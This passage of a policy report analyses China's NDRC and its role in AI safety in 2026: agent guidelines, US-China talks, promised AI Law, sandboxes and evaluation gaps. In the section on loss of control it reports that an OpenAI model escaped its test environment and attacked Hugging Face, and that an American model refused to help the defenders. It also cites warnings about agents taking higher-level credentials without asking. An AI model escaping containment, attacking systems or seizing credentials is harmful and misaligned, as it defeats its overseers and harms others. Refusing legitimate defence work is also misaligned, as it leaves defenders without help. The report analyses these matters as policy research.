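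Chambers makes the opposite case, arguing that start-ups like Manus benefit from China's data, infrastructure and relatively cheap engineers, and that China loses the return if they sell to an American company as soon as they succeed. The new financing suggests that a famous agent company can still raise money after a prohibition. It is weak evidence about unknown start-ups, whose investors could not rely on such publicity. Data on where new founders register their companies would test the objection better.

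### The May 2026 opinions on AI agents

On 8 May, eleven days after the Manus decision, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued opinions on AI agents, covering how they behave and where people should use them. The agencies define agents as systems with "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in a translation by the newsletter Sinocism. A chatbot that only answers questions would not normally qualify, but one that can remember a request, choose a taxi service and book the car would.

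Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) lists four priorities: technical foundations and standards, security safeguards, 19 application scenarios and an innovation ecosystem. The scenarios cover much the same fields as AI Plus, including social governance. Community workers in one Wuhan district, for example, already enter residents' requests into an agent that drafts replies and assigns the work, according to Xinhua's *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (2026).

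The safeguards come closer to AI safety than anything in the Manus case. The agencies call safety, reliability and trustworthiness "bottom-line requirements" and want tools that can detect, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over an agent's behaviour as risks. These could occur even if the agent's owner meant no harm.

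The opinions do not themselves bind companies, but they support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which would be binding once issued. For now they mostly encourage the use of agents. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer cited by Caixin, said they give government bodies, state-owned firms and technology platforms a policy basis for pilots. In November Xinhua reported that agent adoption among Chinese companies had risen from 17.3 percent at the end of 2024 to 40.3 percent in the first half of 2026. The opinions can't have caused much of that rise, since they came out less than two months before the period ended.

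MIIT has since taken the firmer step of bringing agents preinstalled on phones and other devices under its rules for connecting equipment to telecom networks, in a notice reported in November. 东方财富网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026) describes this as requiring agents to be licensed before they can operate. It also cites a warning from the China Academy of Industrial Internet about agents that find and use higher-level credentials without asking the user. MIIT can act on that risk through device approvals, a power the NDRC doesn't have.

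### How joint documents divide the work

The NDRC also signed the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published in January with seven other bodies. By 2027 the signatories want three to five general-purpose models used deeply in manufacturing, 1,000 high-level industrial agents and 500 widely used applications. They also plan to choose 1,000 companies as examples for others.

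The document doesn't assign tasks to each signatory, but many tasks match powers the agencies already had. The education ministry can change university courses, and the body that supervises central state-owned enterprises can push them to try AI first. The NDRC's interests are easiest to see in the national computing network and the warning against "involution". The Ministry of Commerce is the natural lead for attracting foreign investors, whom the signatories encourage to develop generative AI in China. Four months later, the review office that the ministry heads with the NDRC blocked Meta's purchase. The two positions are compatible if Beijing welcomes foreign money but not foreign control of leading companies.

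The security provisions mostly follow MIIT's responsibilities. They cover protecting industrial models and training data, reducing hallucinations, and setting standards for testing and emergency response in the "industry and information technology" sector. MIIT and its local counterparts would handle most of this work, including proposed guidelines on sharing risk information.

Responsibility for agents is less clearly divided. The January document proposed a graded management system for them, which might include registration and identity checks. The CAC then took the lead on agents in general in May. A factory agent could fall under both sets of plans. The NDRC signed both but did not take responsibility for checking the agent under either.

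## What the NDRC has said and done about AI safety

NDRC officials said a lot about AI safety in 2026, although the commission does not check AI models for danger. They promised a national AI law, safety standards for a model's whole life cycle, and supervised trials for new products, and they urged developers to report accidents. As of early November, all of this was still a plan. The NDRC had not proposed that anyone test advanced models for dangerous abilities before release, and other bodies were doing most of the technical work on such risks.

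### Talks with the United States

The NDRC took part in the first government talks on AI between China and the United States, held in Geneva in May 2024. Sheehan lists the Chinese delegation in the order China gave, with the foreign ministry leading, followed by MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Party's foreign affairs commission. The NDRC's inclusion shows that Beijing saw AI partly as a matter for its economic planners, but the list doesn't include what they contributed to the talks.

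The Geneva channel ended when the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) blames this mainly on staffing. The generalist diplomats and security officials who ran the talks had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over them. As of June 2026, the two governments had reached only one concrete understanding on AI. In Lima in late 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

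When Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue in May 2026, Sheehan considered the NDRC a logical choice to lead the Chinese side. He Lifeng, the commission's former chairman, opened talks with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York on 20 September, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). AI was on the agenda along with trade and critical minerals. But the Ministry of Commerce announced the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, and its spokesman did not mention the NDRC in the remarks carried by Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng's role is weak evidence that the commission took part.

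The two governments also agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents and scheduled another round of talks for November. Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to state media, suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. Bessent expected the talks to cover testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel.

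### Offers to other countries

The NDRC's statements in June and July were mostly about international cooperation. On 17 June Zhou Haibing, an NDRC vice-chair, helped present a government white paper on global governance. Zhou promised that China would manage risks, "explore" regulatory cooperation on AI and work with others to guard against its dangers, according to 每经网's *国家发展改革委：中国将探索开展人工智能监管合作* (2026). Zhou also backed the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance and criticised closed technology and monopolies. These pledges were offers to other governments and placed no new duties on Chinese developers.

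A month later, on the day of Xi's speech to the World AI Conference, the NDRC published an action plan for international cooperation on AI. Yicai's *事关人工智能，国家发展改革委，最新发布* (2026) reproduces the plan's eight "actions". Most are about sharing things that help countries use AI, such as data, computing power, open-source models and training. In the seventh, which is about *anquan*, the NDRC proposes a joint governance mechanism, the exchange of information on cyber threats, cooperation in emergencies and measures against the misuse of AI. It also wants research to make AI more explainable, transparent and safe.

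The plan has no deadlines and doesn't assign any of this work to an agency. Its third action encourages countries to share general-purpose models and adapt them locally, but once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back if someone discovers a dangerous ability. To address this risk, the NDRC proposes that countries write security guidelines for open-source AI together, which could help before a release but would do much less afterwards.

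### Wang Ruomeng's answer of 3 November

The NDRC's most detailed statement on AI safety came at a press conference about new sources of economic growth. Wang Ruomeng, the deputy department head who had set out the commission's AI priorities in July, was asked how China would keep AI development healthy. Wang promised to build *anquan* into research, applications and governance. According to 每经网's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026), the answer covered rules, supervision, shared responsibility and effects on society.

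Wang promised faster work on a "fundamental and comprehensive" AI law. Other legislation would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. China would also set safety standards and ethical guidelines for the full life cycle of AI, presumably from development through use. Officials would review the rules periodically and change those that no longer fit. Such reviews make sense for a fast-moving technology, but they could also loosen strict rules.

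The part on supervision was largely about making compliance easier. Wang promised transition periods, predictable requirements, advice for each industry and lower compliance costs. The NDRC would also support regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies may test products under relaxed or adapted rules. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) traces the idea to the 15th Five-Year Plan, which calls on officials to explore sandboxes.

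Wang wanted each sandbox to have procedures for application, testing, use and exit, and a plan prepared in advance to contain risks. A hospital might, for example, apply to try a diagnostic model on a limited number of patients while doctors check every result. Wang didn't describe the exit rules, which would matter most in such a case because they would determine whether a model that did badly had to be withdrawn or could move into ordinary use anyway. In 每经网's account of the answer, the sandboxes are the only measure that Wang assigned to the NDRC by name, and their stated purpose is to give companies more room for trial and error.

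On responsibility, Wang said that government departments should coordinate better and recognise each other's regulatory findings, which could save a company from proving the same thing to both the CAC and MIIT. Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. Such reporting could be valuable, since a near miss at one company may help others avoid an accident. But the verb Wang used, *tuidong* (推动), means to promote or push forward, which is weaker than to require. Wang did not say who would receive the reports, how serious an incident would have to be or what would happen to a company that failed to report one.

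The last part covered jobs, legal rights and mental health. The government would monitor the risk of AI replacing workers, adapt social insurance to new kinds of work and provide a basic safety net. It would also add occupations such as model trainer and data annotator to the national list. Singer's graduates probably want other kinds of jobs. Wang again did not say at what level of job losses adoption should slow.

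To protect people's rights, Wang promised better tools for tracing the misuse of AI and a crackdown on crimes committed with it, with particular protection for children and older people. Wang also wanted to protect mental health by preventing addiction to AI and emotional dependence on it. The CAC and four other agencies had already issued rules on this subject in April, in their interim measures on humanlike AI services.

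### Did Wang mean AI escaping human control?

Some press reports linked Wang's plan to the danger of AI escaping human control. 凤凰网, drawing on Bloomberg, presented it as China's response to that danger. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press coverage, repeats a description of the proposals as among the most comprehensive of their kind.

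Wang's reported answer doesn't go that far, and it doesn't contain the usual Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控). The harms Wang named were discrimination, deepfakes, privacy leaks, crime, unemployment and emotional dependence, all of which can happen when an AI system does what its owner wants.

The press had some grounds for the connection. In other remarks that day, Wang said that several AI safety incidents had occurred worldwide in 2026 and that a Chinese model had recently helped respond to one of them, according to 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). Wang was probably referring to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked the platform. The defenders used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu,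 after an American model refused to help.

Wang concluded that no company, industry or country could handle AI safety alone, and called for countries to develop safety standards together and coordinate vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency responses. Loss of control may be one of the worries behind the plan, as it was when Wang called for human control in July. But Wang proposed no specific measures to prevent a model from escaping or to regain control of one that had.

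### Where the AI Law stands

By November 2026 the AI Law had been promised but not passed. In July the NDRC's spokesman had said that the commission would speed up the legislative process, as IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported. Wang repeated the commitment three months later. Neither official named the body drafting the law or gave a date for it. Only the National People's Congress or its standing committee can pass a Chinese law, so the NDRC can help prepare the AI Law but can't enact it.

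Chinese scholars have published drafts of their own. One is by a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Its first version dates from August 2023, and DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) provides it in English. The draft is an unofficial proposal, so it is poor evidence of what the government's law will contain.

### How the proposals compare with frontier governance

In the statements discussed here, the NDRC has not proposed capability thresholds, pre-release testing or a power to halt a model, which proposals for governing frontier models often include. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which extra duties begin, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Pre-release testing would show whether a model has reached that level. A halting power would let an authority stop a model's release or further training if the developer can't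 make it safe.

A few of its ideas could lead in that direction. Life-cycle safety standards might eventually include tests for dangerous abilities. The Five-Year Plan also mentions "trigger-based supervision", in which officials step in when something crosses a set threshold. That threshold could be a level of capability, but it could just as easily be a number of customer complaints. Sandboxes involve testing, but companies would choose whether to apply, and a developer with a dangerous model would have little reason to.

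The CAC's checks on public chatbots don't fill these gaps, because they have focused mainly on political content and don't cover models used only in-house. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues cite press reports from July that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Such controls would protect valuable technology by restricting foreign access, but they wouldn't show whether a model was safe to use in China.

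The United States doesn't have a complete system either. An executive order of June 2026 set up classified testing of advanced models for cyber abilities and encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Asia Society stresses that participation is voluntary. But the American approach is more specific than Wang's, because it specifies a dangerous ability and when to test for it. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in Caixin, argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which Wang's answer barely covered.

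### Who does the technical work

The closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks comes from bodies linked to the CAC. TC260, the standards committee behind the chatbot filing guidance, and CNCERT, a cybersecurity response centre, published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. The new version covers loss of human control and the use of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also introduces a system for grading risks. The framework is a reference document without legal force, but the risks it describes are much closer to the concerns of frontier AI governance than anything in Wang's answer.

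TC260 is now using the framework to plan technical standards. Sheehan reports that WG9, a new working group on AI safety and security, is leading many of them, and expects the group to become important in how the Chinese state deals with frontier risks. If the NDRC's promised life-cycle standards come to cover dangerous abilities, WG9 would be an obvious group to write them.

Observers disagree about how much this work has changed what regulators do. Sheehan thinks that over the past two years or so the CAC and its subordinate bodies have widened their attention beyond political content to cyberattacks, psychological harm and AI agents. Graylin talked to people close to the regulators in July 2026 and found that the regulators still mostly understood safety as security and control of information. Both could be right, because standards writers can take up a new risk years before inspectors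 start checking for it.

The NDRC has a more direct link to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. CnAISDA began in 2025 as a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under MIIT. Sheehan traces it to 2024, when foreign contacts told China that it would need a safety institute to be considered for a new international network of such institutes. Several parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of the new body. Sheehan and others were told that it ended up under the NDRC, though it is not formally part of the government.

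Even if that is correct, it gives the commission little technical capacity. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers*, found that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do. They also found that its relationship with the government is unclear and that its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. CnAISDA brings together experts who take catastrophic risks seriously, so it may influence what NDRC officials hear about AI.

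### A safety coordinator, or growth policy with safety added?

The NDRC is arguably becoming a coordinator for AI safety. If Sheehan's account is right, it already coordinates AI policy as a whole, and it may have won the contest for CnAISDA. Its officials now speak for the government on the AI Law, incident reporting and cooperation between regulators. The agencies with a stake in AI risk range from the CAC to the security services, so someone has to bring them together, and the NDRC's rank and money make it a plausible choice.

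The other reading, which Asia Society leans towards, is that the NDRC has added safety language to its growth policy. Asia Society describes the NDRC as gaining influence over AI but not primarily a technical agency, and as focusing more on data centres and industrial policy than on the safety of frontier models. The November answer supports this reading better than the first reading. Wang promised lower compliance costs in some detail but was vague about incident reporting, and gave the NDRC the job of supporting sandboxes.

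The NDRC's discussion of AI safety has broadened since AI Plus, whose short safety passage was mostly about defects in models. By November the NDRC was also talking about vulnerabilities, incident reports and international warnings. These would be useful parts of a safety system if another agency made them compulsory. For now, the NDRC is probably best described as a coordinator of AI policy, and safety has become a larger part of that policy.

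Coordination can't substitute for an evaluator of frontier risks with real authority, which Asia Society considers missing in China. It argues that the Chinese bodies able to test advanced models lack power over developers, while the powerful agencies lack the skills to test. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has much of the necessary expertise because it builds large models and runs OpenCompass, a testing system with hundreds of benchmarks. But it would be evaluating its own competitors, and Triolo, writing in Graylin and colleagues, finds little public evidence that it can legally demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

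Triolo objects that looking for a single Chinese safety institute may be a mistake, because Beijing often spreads a task across several organisations. A network can do good research and share the work of testing, but it is less suited to deciding whether a model may be released, because someone has to make and answer for that decision. Triolo accepts that China has not yet turned its scattered strengths into a trusted national capability. The AI Law could name an evaluator and give it access to models, but Wang did not say whether it would.
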